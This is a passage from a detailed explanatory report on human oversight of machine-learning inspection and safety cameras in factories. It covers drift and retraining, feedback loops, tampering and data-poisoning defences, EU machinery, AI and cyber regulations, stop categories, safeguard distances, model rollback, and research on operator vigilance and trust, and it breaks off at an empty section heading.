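Retraining is an obvious way to deal with drift. HVM Catapult's testers found that the fabric inspection system reacted "very poorly" to new kinds of normal fabric, and warned that an ordinary change of material batch could have caused mass false rejects. *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025) argues for models that learn continually on the shop floor, because plants that produce small batches keep introducing new variants.

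The best-documented recent example comes from Uddeholm, a Swedish steelmaker. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) describes a model for the vacuum pumps of a remelting furnace there. A pumping cycle lasts up to 20 minutes, and the model uses the first two minutes of pressure readings to predict the lowest pressure the pump will reach, so that staff can stop a bad cycle early. Software compares the distribution of recent data with a reference and checks whether the difference is unusual compared with earlier differences. If it is, the software automatically retrains the model and updates the reference.

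The best version predicted 12% better than a model that was never updated, and explained about 94% of the variation in the final pressure. A version that retrained at short fixed intervals, without detecting drift, explained about 92%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from frequent retraining, with the drift detector adding a little.

At Uddeholm, unlike with Camera A, a sensor measures the true answer at the end of each full cycle. But if staff stop a cycle because the model predicts a bad result, nobody learns what pressure the pump would have reached, so the data rarely show when the model was too pessimistic. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Letting a few doubtful cycles run to the end would weaken this loop.

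With Camera A, the loop would run through the operator. Suppose the software retrains every night on the verdicts that operators accepted, and a hurried operator confirms all 293 rejects. The model then learns that all 293 were defective, although 198 were good, and that the five cracked brackets it passed were good. If the plant tests the model against these labels, its accuracy will be 100%, because the labels are the model's own verdicts.

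Corrections can also start a feedback loop. The testers of the fabric system suggested adding reviewed false alarms to its stored good examples, as in the Newcastle experiments. If a reviewer mistakes a real flaw for a false alarm, the system won't flag the next flaw of that kind, so no operator will have a chance to correct the mistake.

Slow deterioration is even harder to notice. If a press tool wears a little each day and the model updates its standard for a good bracket each night, no single day looks unusual. A drift detector that updates its reference along with the model has the same problem. The plant should keep a fixed set of brackets, measured with a gauge and never used for training, and test every new version of the model on them before using it on the line. It should also keep the previous version so that the engineer can go back to it.

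If a high-risk AI system keeps learning, Article 15 of the AI Act requires its provider to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. Such a system is also "self-evolving" under the Machinery Regulation, on either reading of that phrase. The draft rules for medicines are stricter. PIC/S states that models that learn automatically during use should not be used in critical applications. That position may soften, because the EU's medicines agency (EMA) is reassessing the exclusion of adaptive models, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected a final text by the end of the year.

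## Checking security and tampering

Drift and wear cause most changes in a camera's results, but sometimes a person causes them, on purpose or without permission. In a learned system, that person may have tampered with the training data, the input images, or the deployed model and its settings.

### Attacks and faults

Data poisoning, the corruption of training data, damages a model before it reaches the factory. Rožanec and colleagues cite research in which poisoning left a model unable to detect hotspots in integrated circuit boards. A supplier can also inherit the problem by adapting a ready-made model. A poisoned model may still pass its tests if the test pictures come from the same corrupted source.

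Someone can manipulate a model's inputs without changing the model, by altering a part, a picture or a scene so that the model misjudges it. The logs may still show the system working normally.

Someone may also change the model or its settings without authorisation, for example by raising Camera A's threshold or shrinking Camera B's stop zone. This can happen to any machine, but the effect is harder to assess in a learned system because an engineer has to test both versions of the model to find out what the change does.

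Faults happen by accident, so engineers can work with failure rates. If Camera B and a laser scanner each independently miss a person once in 1,000 times, both miss the same person once in a million times. That calculation does not apply to an attacker who can change the settings of both. An attacker may also choose the worst moment or delete the record of a change. Random gauge checks are still useful against an attacker because nobody can predict which brackets the operator will pick.

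### What the screen can show

The simplest useful item to show operators is the name and version of the running model. An operator who saw version 14 yesterday and sees version 15 today can report the change without understanding either model.

A digital signature is a cryptographic check that shows whether the model file has changed since the supplier or engineer released it. The screen might read "Model 14, released 3 March, unaltered". "Unaltered" is more accurate than "safe", because a model trained on corrupted data can still carry a valid signature.

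When a setting changes, the operator needs to see the old value, the new value, the time and the account, for example "Threshold 0.62 to 0.81, 23:10, maintenance 2". Somebody other than the account's owner may have used the login, and if six people share the password, the entry does little to identify who made the change.

Comparing sensors can reveal problems that don't appear in the change record. A light barrier at the reject bin can count the brackets that fall in, and the screen can show that count beside the camera software's count. For Camera B, the screen can show whether the laser scanner also finds the zone empty. When the sensors' results differ, operators can't tell from the difference alone which sensor is wrong, so the robot should slow down or stop until somebody has checked.

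The screen should clearly show when the connection is lost, because a frozen picture of an empty zone looks just like a live one. It should display the picture's age and replace an old picture with a warning. The machine must also stay safe on its own. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an interrupted network connection must not create a hazardous situation, start the machine unexpectedly or keep it from stopping.

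### What to leave to security staff

An operator cannot tell from the screen whether somebody corrupted the training data years ago, stole a password or copied the model. Finding out requires access to network records, user accounts and the supplier's files, and the training to interpret them. The interface people use to oversee the system also needs protection, because anyone who can falsify the screen or block its alarms can hide other tampering.

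An alarm should therefore give the operator a task that fits the operator's job, such as "Model file has changed. Stop the line, hold passed parts, call security on 4410." "Signature check failed" is accurate but leaves the operator unsure what to do. The operator makes the process safe, notes the time and what the screen showed, and does not reload the software, because that could destroy evidence. The engineer tests the camera and compares the model and settings with the approved versions. Security staff secure the logs, examine the accounts and decide when the system may go back on the network.

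The operator should not have to decide whether an attack has taken place before making that call. Most calls will be about a forgotten update or a loose cable, but if the plant blames people for false alarms, they will soon report fewer real problems. Rožanec and colleagues describe a security framework that reduces false alarms by matching computer records with physical data, using time and production sequence. For example, a login at 23:10 means little by itself but is more suspicious if the reject rate changes with the next bracket.

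### Half as many rejects

Suppose Camera A rejected its usual 293 of 10,000 brackets yesterday, and the line stopped at ten in the evening. This morning the camera is rejecting about half as many.

In the first hour, the operator sees nine rejects among 625 brackets instead of the expected 18 or so. This is only weak evidence of a problem, because chance alone produces nine or fewer in roughly one hour in 80, which is about once in a five-day week on this line. After four hours, the count is 37 instead of 73, which chance can hardly explain. But by then 2,500 brackets have passed the camera, so it is better to run the test brackets as soon as the rate looks odd.

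Better parts from the presses could explain only part of the fall in rejections. Even if every bracket were good, the camera would still wrongly reject 2% of them, or 200 a day. A fall to about 147 means that good brackets are also getting lower scores than before, perhaps because a new batch of steel has a cleaner surface.

A changed threshold is the easiest cause to confirm. The software can count how many of this morning's brackets would have exceeded yesterday's threshold. If the answer is about 73, the scores have not changed and the threshold explains the whole drop. The remaining causes leave other traces:

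| Cause | Scores of this morning's brackets | Record of model and settings | Fixed set of test brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner-looking parts | Lower | No change | Same scores as before |
| Changed threshold | Same as before | New threshold | Same scores, but the camera may pass more of them |
| Dirty lens | Lower | No change | Lower scores, which recover after cleaning |
| Changed model | Different | New version or failed signature | Different scores, which cleaning does not restore |

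Tampering has no row because it can produce several of these patterns. The camera's scores would look the same whether a shift leader raised the threshold to keep the bin from overflowing or an outsider did it with the shift leader's password. Security staff have to ask the person whose account was used whether they made the change. If they didn't, the plant has a security incident.

The table also assumes the record can be trusted. If the screen reports 147 rejects at the end of the day and the light barrier has counted 293, the fault lies in the counting or the display, and the operator should stop relying on the screen. The operator should also stop relying on it if the camera suddenly passes test brackets it used to reject, even though the lens is clean and the record shows no change.

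Whatever the cause, the operator's first step is to hold the brackets that have passed since the last good test. The plant loses a few hours if the parts really are better, but otherwise the hold keeps cracked brackets from reaching customers while the engineer looks for the reason.

### Data provenance in the STAR project

None of these checks can detect whether someone corrupted the training data before the model's release. STAR, the EU project whose inspection experiments compared heat maps with similar pictures, also worked on this problem. It received about €6 million in public funding between 2021 and 2023, according to *STAR*, a project page from EFFRA, a European association for factory research.

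*Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing* (Soldatos and Kyriazis, 2021) describes a system for recording provenance, meaning where data came from and what has happened to them. Software probes collect data from the machines, and ordinary databases store them. A blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter, holds only descriptions, such as a dataset's location, volume and statistical properties and the configuration of the algorithm. A checking program can later compare the training data with the recorded statistics. Suppose the ledger shows that 400 of Camera A's 5,000 training pictures showed defects, but the files now contain only 310 such pictures. Somebody has changed the data or their labels, and an expert can look for the reason before anyone retrains the model.

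The comparison reveals only changes made after the sealing. Statistics can also miss a change that does not affect the totals. A digital fingerprint of every file would catch any later change, but no such record can show that the original labels were right.

The designers rejected public blockchains as too slow. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, while they wanted to store several hundred records a second. They chose a private network, in which one governing organisation decides who may take part. This weakens the case for a blockchain, because a plant that runs every computer in the network could get much of the same protection from a signed log and a copy kept elsewhere. A blockchain makes more sense when a supplier, an integrator and a plant all add records but do not fully trust one another. Soldatos and Kyriazis list this among the reasons to use one.

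Other components search a collection of known attacks and suggest countermeasures, and security experts decide which ones to activate. The system is meant for the factory's security teams, so the operator at the belt would not normally use it.

There is little evidence that the system works. In 2021 the blockchain was at an early stage and the developers still planned to measure its performance. A year later, Rožanec and colleagues reported that the parts of their wider architecture had been built separately and were not in production use. According to CORDIS, the partners had built a testbed by the end of the project that showed how attacks affect neural networks. They also found that pictures masked with LIME, a method for showing which regions influenced a verdict, were robust against manipulated inputs. CORDIS gives no detection rates or false-alarm counts for the defences, from the testbed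 or STAR's three industrial pilots. STAR showed that engineers can build such a system, but a plant would still have to measure how much tampering it catches on a working line.

### Article 15(5) and section 1.1.9

Article 15(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against corrupted training data or pre-trained components, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Recital 76, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also mentions weaknesses in the underlying computer infrastructure. The phrase "third parties" fits an outsider better than a shift leader who changes a threshold without permission.

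Like Article 14, this article covers neither camera directly, but the coming machinery requirements for high-risk AI have to reflect it.

Section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III, "Protection against corruption", applies from 20 January 2027, whether or not a system is high-risk or self-evolving. Manufacturers must ensure that connecting another device does not create a hazard. They must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must be able to show at all times, in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software or configuration, including changes made by the shift leader.

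For Camera B, the critical software and data include the model and the zone limits. The section barely covers the training images, which normally stay with the supplier. For Camera A, a new threshold is a change of configuration, but the manufacturer can argue that the requirement does not apply because the change endangers nobody. A buyer who wants a record of threshold changes should require one in the contract.

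Section 1.1.9 sets no retention period for the evidence. The five-year and one-year periods for logs are in section 1.2.1. Section 1.1.9 also does not reserve the evidence for authorities, so a manufacturer may show it to the operator and the employer.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It therefore applies to both cameras, whatever their risk class, if a supplier sells them, but not to a camera that a plant builds only for itself.

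The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents within 24 hours (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products sold before then are exempt from those duties unless someone substantially modifies them later, but the reporting duty covers them even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them (Addleshaw Goddard, *CRA reporting obligations*). This matters in factories, where machines often outlast their software support.

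The European Union's Act requires manufacturers to assess security risks in the product's working environment and to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Industrial products that stay in use longer should get longer support. For high-risk AI, the assessment should cover data poisoning and manipulated inputs.

Where technically feasible, manufacturers should supply security updates separately from new functions. Camera A's engineer can then fix a security flaw without receiving a new model and repeating the accuracy tests. Automatic updates are not required where they could disrupt industrial operations, so somebody in the plant has to schedule them.

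Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can help a manufacturer satisfy sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the overlap. This is awkward because section 1.1.9 applies almost eleven months before most of the Act, and the timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists further standards for 30 October 2027. The industry groups that asked for a postponement had a reasonable point, although machines sold in the meantime need protection just as much.

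### IEC 62443

IEC 62443, the best-known series of industrial security standards, divides the work between the plant's owner, the companies that install and maintain its systems, and the product suppliers. The owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between them. Each zone gets a target level from 1 (protection against casual misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). A plant might put Camera B's safety controller in its own zone so that someone who gets into the office network cannot reach the robot's stop function.

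The series covers who may load a model and how the plant protects the model afterwards, but it was written for control systems in general and includes no test for poisoned training data. A part of the series counts as a harmonised standard only if the Official Journal cites that part.

It also prohibits security measures from blocking essential functions. The system may require a password to change Camera B's zones and may lock an account after repeated wrong attempts, but neither measure may prevent the operator from stopping the robot.

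## Stopping, overriding and correcting the system

Stopping a machine, changing its settings, disregarding an output and overriding an output are four separate powers, though people easily confuse the last two. Different people should hold these powers, and the screen has to confirm something different for each.

### Four interventions

Disregarding an output means not acting on it, as when a technician reads a vibration alert and leaves the machine running. This is possible only when the output is advice: if Camera A's verdict goes straight to the gate, an operator who ignores it changes nothing. The person assigned the task should be able to disregard advice without asking a superior. The interface should record that someone saw the output and decided not to act, with an entry such as "Alert read, bearing to run until Saturday". Otherwise the log will not show whether the technician rejected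 the advice or never opened it.

In an override, the machine carries out a person's decision instead of the system's output. For example, an operator might send a rejected bracket on to packing, or set the furnace to 840 °C when the optimiser proposed 860 °C. Operators should be able to override decisions about single parts and change values within a range that an engineer has set. With Camera B, they should be able to override only to slow or stop the machine.

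The interface has to confirm whether an override applies to one bracket or all brackets of that type, and whether it applies once or until somebody cancels it. If the night shift leaves the furnace in manual mode, the morning operator may assume that the optimiser is still controlling it. Touch screens add the risk of pressing the wrong control, because one area of the screen can have many functions. The European Commission's 2024 guide to the old Machinery Directive suggests that the software show the intended action and wait for confirmation before sending a signal to the motors or valves.

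A stop should never wait for the operator to confirm it. Anyone near the machine, including a cleaner, should be able to stop it. The interface then has to use a sensor at the arm to verify that movement has stopped, because "Stop sent" means only that the interface sent the command. It should also show any remaining danger, such as a load in the gripper.

Fewer people should be able to restart the machine than to stop it. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency-stop button must not set anything moving. The operator must be able to make sure from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, with enough time for people to leave or prevent the start. If a dirty lens caused the stop, a person has to check the zone because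 Camera B cannot.

The Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself if this creates no hazardous situation. A supplier should not use this exception to let Camera B's robot resume as soon as the camera detects an empty zone, because if the model stopped detecting somebody crouching there, the arm would start moving beside them. A restart button outside the zones is safer, provided the operator checks the zones before pressing it.

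Changing the model or its settings affects every later output. An authorised engineer can make these changes alone for Camera A, but a second person should approve each change for Camera B. The interface should show the running version, its settings and which tests that combination has passed. Operators also need a way to request a change and learn the outcome. An operator who overrides the system forty times a day to send the same kind of bracket on to packing is making up for a fault in the model or the threshold.

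### Safe states and stop categories

A safe state is a condition in which the machine can remain without endangering anyone. For many machines this is standstill, but there are several ways to reach it. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises:

- **Category 0:** the control system cuts the power immediately.
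- **Category 1:** the control system brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2:** the control system brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

According to sensor manufacturer wenglor's page *Stop Category*, category 2 is not permitted for stopping a machine in a dangerous situation, because the power stays on and a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again. The Machinery Regulation allows the power to stay on after a stop for operational reasons, such as a quicker restart, if the control system monitors the standstill.

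An emergency stop has to work in every operating mode, but under the Regulation it may serve only as a backup to other safeguards. According to the European Commission's guide, it provides no protection by itself, because somebody first has to notice the danger and reach the button.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, reflects this order of importance. Its 2025 edition grades safety functions by how reliably they must work, from a (lowest) to e (highest). *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from IBF Solutions, a firm that sells software for CE marking, gives the default levels as c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop, which a safeguard such as Camera B triggers automatically. Designers may choose other levels if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

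### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

Suppose Camera B's robot is using an electromagnet to carry a 15-kilogram press tool. If the emergency stop cut all power, the tool would fall. From 1.5 metres, it would hit the floor in just over half a second, at almost 20 km/h, and could crush the foot of the person the stop was meant to protect. A better design cuts power to the arm's motors but keeps the magnet powered. The Commission's guide allows this because an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and the guide gives falling parts as an example of such a risk.

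The new ISO 10218 also requires a safe normal stop, such as for the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, the robot should stop without unintentionally releasing its load, and having this function should make people less likely to misuse the emergency stop.

A furnace takes much longer to reach a safe state. Closing the gas valve ends the heating, but the walls stay hot for hours. If the stop button also switched off the cooling pump, the water in the cooling jacket could boil. The guide lists cooling systems and dust extractors among the functions that may have to keep running. The screen should show something like "Gas off, cooling on, 620 °C". Otherwise, an operator who hears a pump after pressing stop may think the stop has failed and switch off the main supply.

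The Regulation exempts the few machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for example because faster braking could break parts off. According to the guide, the normal stop on these machines has to be easy to find and reach, even for people who don't know the machine.

The stop controls must also stop related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running. For example, if Camera A's belt stops while the press keeps pushing brackets onto it, the brackets pile up and somebody may reach in to clear them. Where a line has several stop zones, the guide calls for clear marking of which equipment belongs to which zone.

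### Half a second and two and a half

Engineers use a formula from the standard ISO 13855 to work out how far a safeguard has to be from the danger. The older version was S = K × T + C. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives the version in force since November 2024:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the minimum distance between where the safeguard reacts and the hazard zone. K is the speed at which a person approaches, which is 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. DDS is how far a part of the body can get past the safeguard before it reacts. Controls, Drives & Automation identifies DDS as the former C. Z is an allowance for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

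If Camera B stops the robot within 0.5 seconds, the first term is

1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm

The inner zone then has to begin at least 0.8 metres, plus the allowances, from the space the arm can reach. Now suppose the camera fails to react and a person at the screen has to stop the robot instead. If that person needs 2 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, T rises to 2.5 seconds:

1,600 × 2.5 = 4,000 mm

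The distance is now 4 metres plus the allowances. Few plants could keep that much floor empty around a robot that people are supposed to work beside. A 2-second response is also possible only if the person is already watching. If they read a message first and take 10 seconds to respond, the distance grows to 20 metres.

These figures assume a fixed hazard zone that includes everywhere the arm can reach. An engineer who measures from the arm's current position has to add the distance the arm travels before it stops. At 1 metre per second, with 0.2 seconds until braking begins and 0.3 seconds of steady braking, the arm travels 20 + 15 = 35 centimetres.

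A supplier calculating T can easily leave out the time a learned detector needs to recognise a person. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard, counts T from the moment the sensing function is actuated. If Camera B takes ten pictures a second and needs three to recognise a person, that person walks another 48 centimetres before the model reacts. The supplier should therefore measure T from the moment the person enters the zone.

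The formula also assumes that the safeguard detects the person. The ISO standard lists two kinds of vision-based device among the safeguards it covers, one using reference patterns and one using stereo vision, but does not name detectors that rely on a learned model. It also excludes running, jumping and falling. Even at the correct distance, therefore, Camera B may not recognise a person in a dark coat, and the robot may not stop in time for someone who runs.

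People cannot take over Camera B's safety function, but they can oversee it over time. Besides testing detection with a dummy, they can measure how long the robot takes to stop. Pilz says that when engineers determine T by measurement, they use the highest of ten values. If that value rises from 0.50 seconds at installation to 0.58 seconds a year later because the brakes have worn, the zone boundary has to move out by 13 centimetres or the robot has to run more slowly. Nobody would notice the longer stopping time by watching the screen. AESIA's general rule is that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more verification and governance it needs.

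A person can help prevent harm when the danger develops slowly. ISO 10218 limits the reduced speed of robots to 250 mm/s. An arm moving at that speed travels about 63 cm in 2.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 m at 1 m/s. If a furnace is 40 °C below its limit and warming by 2 °C a minute, the operator has 20 minutes. Designers should compare the time until harm with the time a person needs to notice, decide and act, plus the time the machine takes to respond.

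ISO 10218 calls Camera B's method "speed and separation monitoring", and its 2025 edition includes a mandatory annex on the separation distance. Camera B's designers should start with that annex, because a standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence over a general one, such as ISO 13855, where the two differ.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited both standards as harmonised standards on 7 September, but under the old Machinery Directive. It also repealed the whole list of standards cited under that Directive from 20 January 2027, the day the Machinery Regulation begins to apply. Manufacturers can rely on the two standards under the Regulation only if the Commission cites them again.

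### Supervising autonomous mobile machines

A driverless truck taking crates of brackets to packing may have nobody near it. The old directive assumed that such a vehicle had a driver, who rode on it, walked beside it or steered it by remote control. The Machinery Regulation introduces a "supervisor" and a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery. Section 3.1.1 defines the function as non-permanent remote surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders.

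Under section 3.2.4, the supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the truck's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. The truck must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The supervisory function must allow the supervisor only to stop the truck, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, so the supervisor can't raise the truck's speed or tell it to ignore an obstacle.

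The truck must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even while following the supervisor's orders. Depending on the risk assessment, it must work in an enclosed, protected area, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. The work is divided the same way for Camera B, because a supervisor may respond too slowly. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in the 10 seconds a supervisor might take to turn from another task.

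One condition in section 3.2.4 is badly worded. The supervisory function may allow "those actions" only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Read literally, "those actions" include stopping, so a supervisor whose video failed could no longer stop the truck. The legislators can hardly have meant that, because section 1.2.1 requires that nothing impede stopping. A sensible design blocks only the commands to start and move when the video fails. It also stops the truck automatically if the supervisory function fails, because the truck must not operate without that function.

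The duty to give alerts is also limited, because a truck can't warn anyone about a person its sensors have failed to recognise, and a supervisor who isn't watching constantly may not see that person either. Section 3.2.4 sets no maximum number of trucks per supervisor and no response time. The Commission's new guide may help, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the explanations on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished.

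### Correcting the model

Operators' overrides show where a model goes wrong, but they are unreliable as training data until somebody has reviewed them. Suppose operators send 900 of Camera A's rejected brackets on to packing in a five-day week. The engineer has a random 100 of them measured first, and four are cracked. This suggests that about 36 of the 900 are cracked, although the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 90.

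The camera alone misses about 25 cracked brackets a week, so the overrides may more than double the number that reach customers. They would also add wrong labels to the training data. Until the error rate falls, someone should measure every bracket before it goes to packing or its label goes into the training data.

The engineer should next sort the overrides by cause, because many may not call for retraining. If the lens is smeared, it needs cleaning. If two operators disagree about the longest acceptable scratch, the plant needs to set a clear limit before anyone labels more pictures. If the model keeps mistaking a new steel finish for damage, that is a good reason to retrain it.

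Even correct overrides are one-sided, because all 900 push the model toward passing more parts and none is an example of a crack it missed. The engineer has to balance them with confirmed defects from the reject bin and with any missed defects that random checks have found.

Labels for Camera B need stricter control. An operator in a hurry may record a stop as a false alarm when somebody was in the zone, and a model trained on that record would learn to miss people. Pressing the restart button should therefore never create a training label. Two people should review the pictures from the stop before anyone creates one.

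### Testing a new version and going back

The engineer can test a retrained model on the plant's fixed set of measured brackets. Suppose version 14 catches 190 of 200 cracked brackets and version 15 catches 192. Version 15 catches seven that version 14 missed, but misses five that version 14 caught. Chance alone often produces a seven-to-five split, so the result is no evidence of an improvement. The engineer should examine the five newly missed brackets and hold back the release if they all have the same kind of crack.

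The next test can take place on the running line. Version 15 scores every bracket while version 14 still controls the gate, and operators measure only the brackets on which the two disagree. The result for one day might be:

| | Brackets | Good | Cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only version 14 rejects | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| Only version 15 rejects | 30 | 27 | 3 |

Version 15 would have made 61 fewer false rejects (88 − 27) and let one fewer cracked bracket escape (3 − 2). Finding this difference among 10,000 brackets requires measuring only the 120 on which the versions disagree, because where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. This method doesn't reveal cracks that both versions miss. A difference of one cracked bracket also proves little, so the test should run for longer.

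Camera B's new model can run alongside the old one in the same way, without controlling the robot. It should take over only after it has also passed the dummy tests with the robot out of production.

Before releasing a new version, the plant should decide which results would require a return to the old one and who may order it. For Camera A, the shift leader should be able to restore the last approved version at any hour without waiting for the engineer. For Camera B, the operator should keep the robot off until an authorised person has restored and tested the old version.

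Returning to an earlier version means restoring its threshold, calibration and image processing along with the model. If version 14 used a threshold of 0.62 and version 15 uses 0.45, restoring only the model would leave the threshold at 0.45, and the camera would reject far too many brackets. After restoring everything, the operator should run the test brackets again, because the lamp or the steel may have changed since version 14 was last used.

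### When a factory becomes the manufacturer

A factory that makes a substantial modification to a machine becomes its manufacturer in law. Under Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial if it meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It makes new protection necessary. This means either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

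A new threshold for Camera A normally does not meet the second condition, because it affects only which brackets pass. An update that Camera B's supplier planned does not meet the first condition, even if it changes how the robot behaves around people, and the supplier remains responsible for it.

Suppose the plant makes Camera B's robot faster than the manufacturer foresaw, and its stopping time rises from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. The first term of the distance formula grows from 0.80 to 1.28 metres. The change is substantial if Camera B cannot monitor the larger zone and the plant needs an extra laser scanner connected to the safety controller, but probably not if a simple fixed fence solves the problem without changing the safety controls.

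The result is less clear if the plant only has to enlarge the zones in the software. This changes the safety control system but adds no guard or protective device, so on a literal reading the third condition is not met. The same difficulty arises when a plant retrains Camera B on its own pictures. If the new model misses more people and the robot needs a second sensor to be safe, the modification is substantial. This is true whether or not the plant installs the sensor, because the definition depends on what the change requires. But if restoring the old model would be enough, one can argue that no new protective device is required.

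Under Article 18, the plant has to ensure that the modified machine meets the Regulation's requirements, carry out the conformity assessment and declare conformity on its sole responsibility. If the risk assessment shows that the change affects only one machine in a connected line, these duties cover only that machine. If the modified product falls into one of the six higher-risk categories, a notified body has to take part in the conformity assessment. On the broad reading of "self-evolving", these categories could include a robot with a frozen but retrained Camera B.

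Under Article 17, an importer or distributor counts as the manufacturer if it modifies a product in a way that might affect compliance, even if the change requires no new protective devices. This threshold is lower than the one for a factory, so a distributor that retrains Camera B before delivery would probably become its manufacturer, while a plant that retrains it afterwards might not.

According to IBF Solutions, the Commission has assigned substantial modification to one of the groups writing its new guide, but the four chapters published by November 2026 did not cover it. Until the guide does, a plant that intends to retrain Camera B should ask the supplier to plan for retraining in the instructions, which should limit the data used and specify the tests each new version must pass. A sentence that merely permits retraining would be a weak basis for doing it. The Regulation counts digital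 changes foreseen by the manufacturer as part of the machine's lifetime, so the supplier has to include their risks in its safety design. Some suppliers will refuse for that reason, and the plant then knows before it starts retraining that it may be responsible for the result.

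## Whether operators can oversee AI in practice

Stopping a machine, overriding it and going back to an older model all depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. Critics of human oversight doubt that people can do this reliably. They argue that people are bad at watching for rare events, trust machines that are usually right, and lose skills they no longer use. If so, an overseer may add little safety but still take the blame for an accident.

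Experiments support the claim about attention, but experiments on trust have produced conflicting results. The claim about skill is based on a few comparisons and a good deal of reasoning, and the conclusion about blame is based on accident cases and argument.

### Three hours between cracked brackets

The best-known version of the argument is in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate the process, then leave the operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.

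On a normal day, Camera A passes 9,707 brackets, of which five are defective, or about one in 1,900. An operator who looked at every passed bracket for six seconds would see a defective one about every three and a quarter hours.

Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this kind of monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour figure doesn't come from inspecting brackets, so a plant should treat it as a warning, not as a safe limit for a rota.

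Another part of the argument rests on reasoning alone. If engineers installed a computer because it decides better than a person, a person cannot judge in real time whether its decisions are right. This is only partly true of Camera A, because an operator can check its decisions with a gauge.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is only one of the ways people misjudge machines. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test items on which an AI model had low confidence. When people saw the model's two candidate answers, they did much better on the items the model had got right but did not improve significantly on those it had got wrong.

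*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the opposite problem. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials, but people overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. These overrides reduced their accuracy to about 64% at most, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

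Too little trust may be the more common error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that concluded this, though context made a large difference. People do have trouble recognising when the machine is wrong, but some respond by accepting too much and others by rejecting too much, so the critics' claim about trust is too simple.

### Skills that nobody practises

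Bainbridge cited studies that compared experienced and inexperienced operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators moved it smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. The comparison is evidence that experienced operators control a process better, but it does not show how quickly they lose that skill.

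Operators who take over also lack current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm hasn't had this preparation, and the process is probably already behaving unusually.

The problem may grow with each generation of staff. Today's operator may have inspected brackets by hand for years before Camera A arrived, but someone hired next year may never do so. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite newer research that links prolonged use of AI to weaker skills and less critical thinking. This is a position paper, and much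 of its evidence comes from office work and programming, so a plant would have to test its own inspectors to learn how fast they lose the ability to spot cracks.

### Responsibility without control

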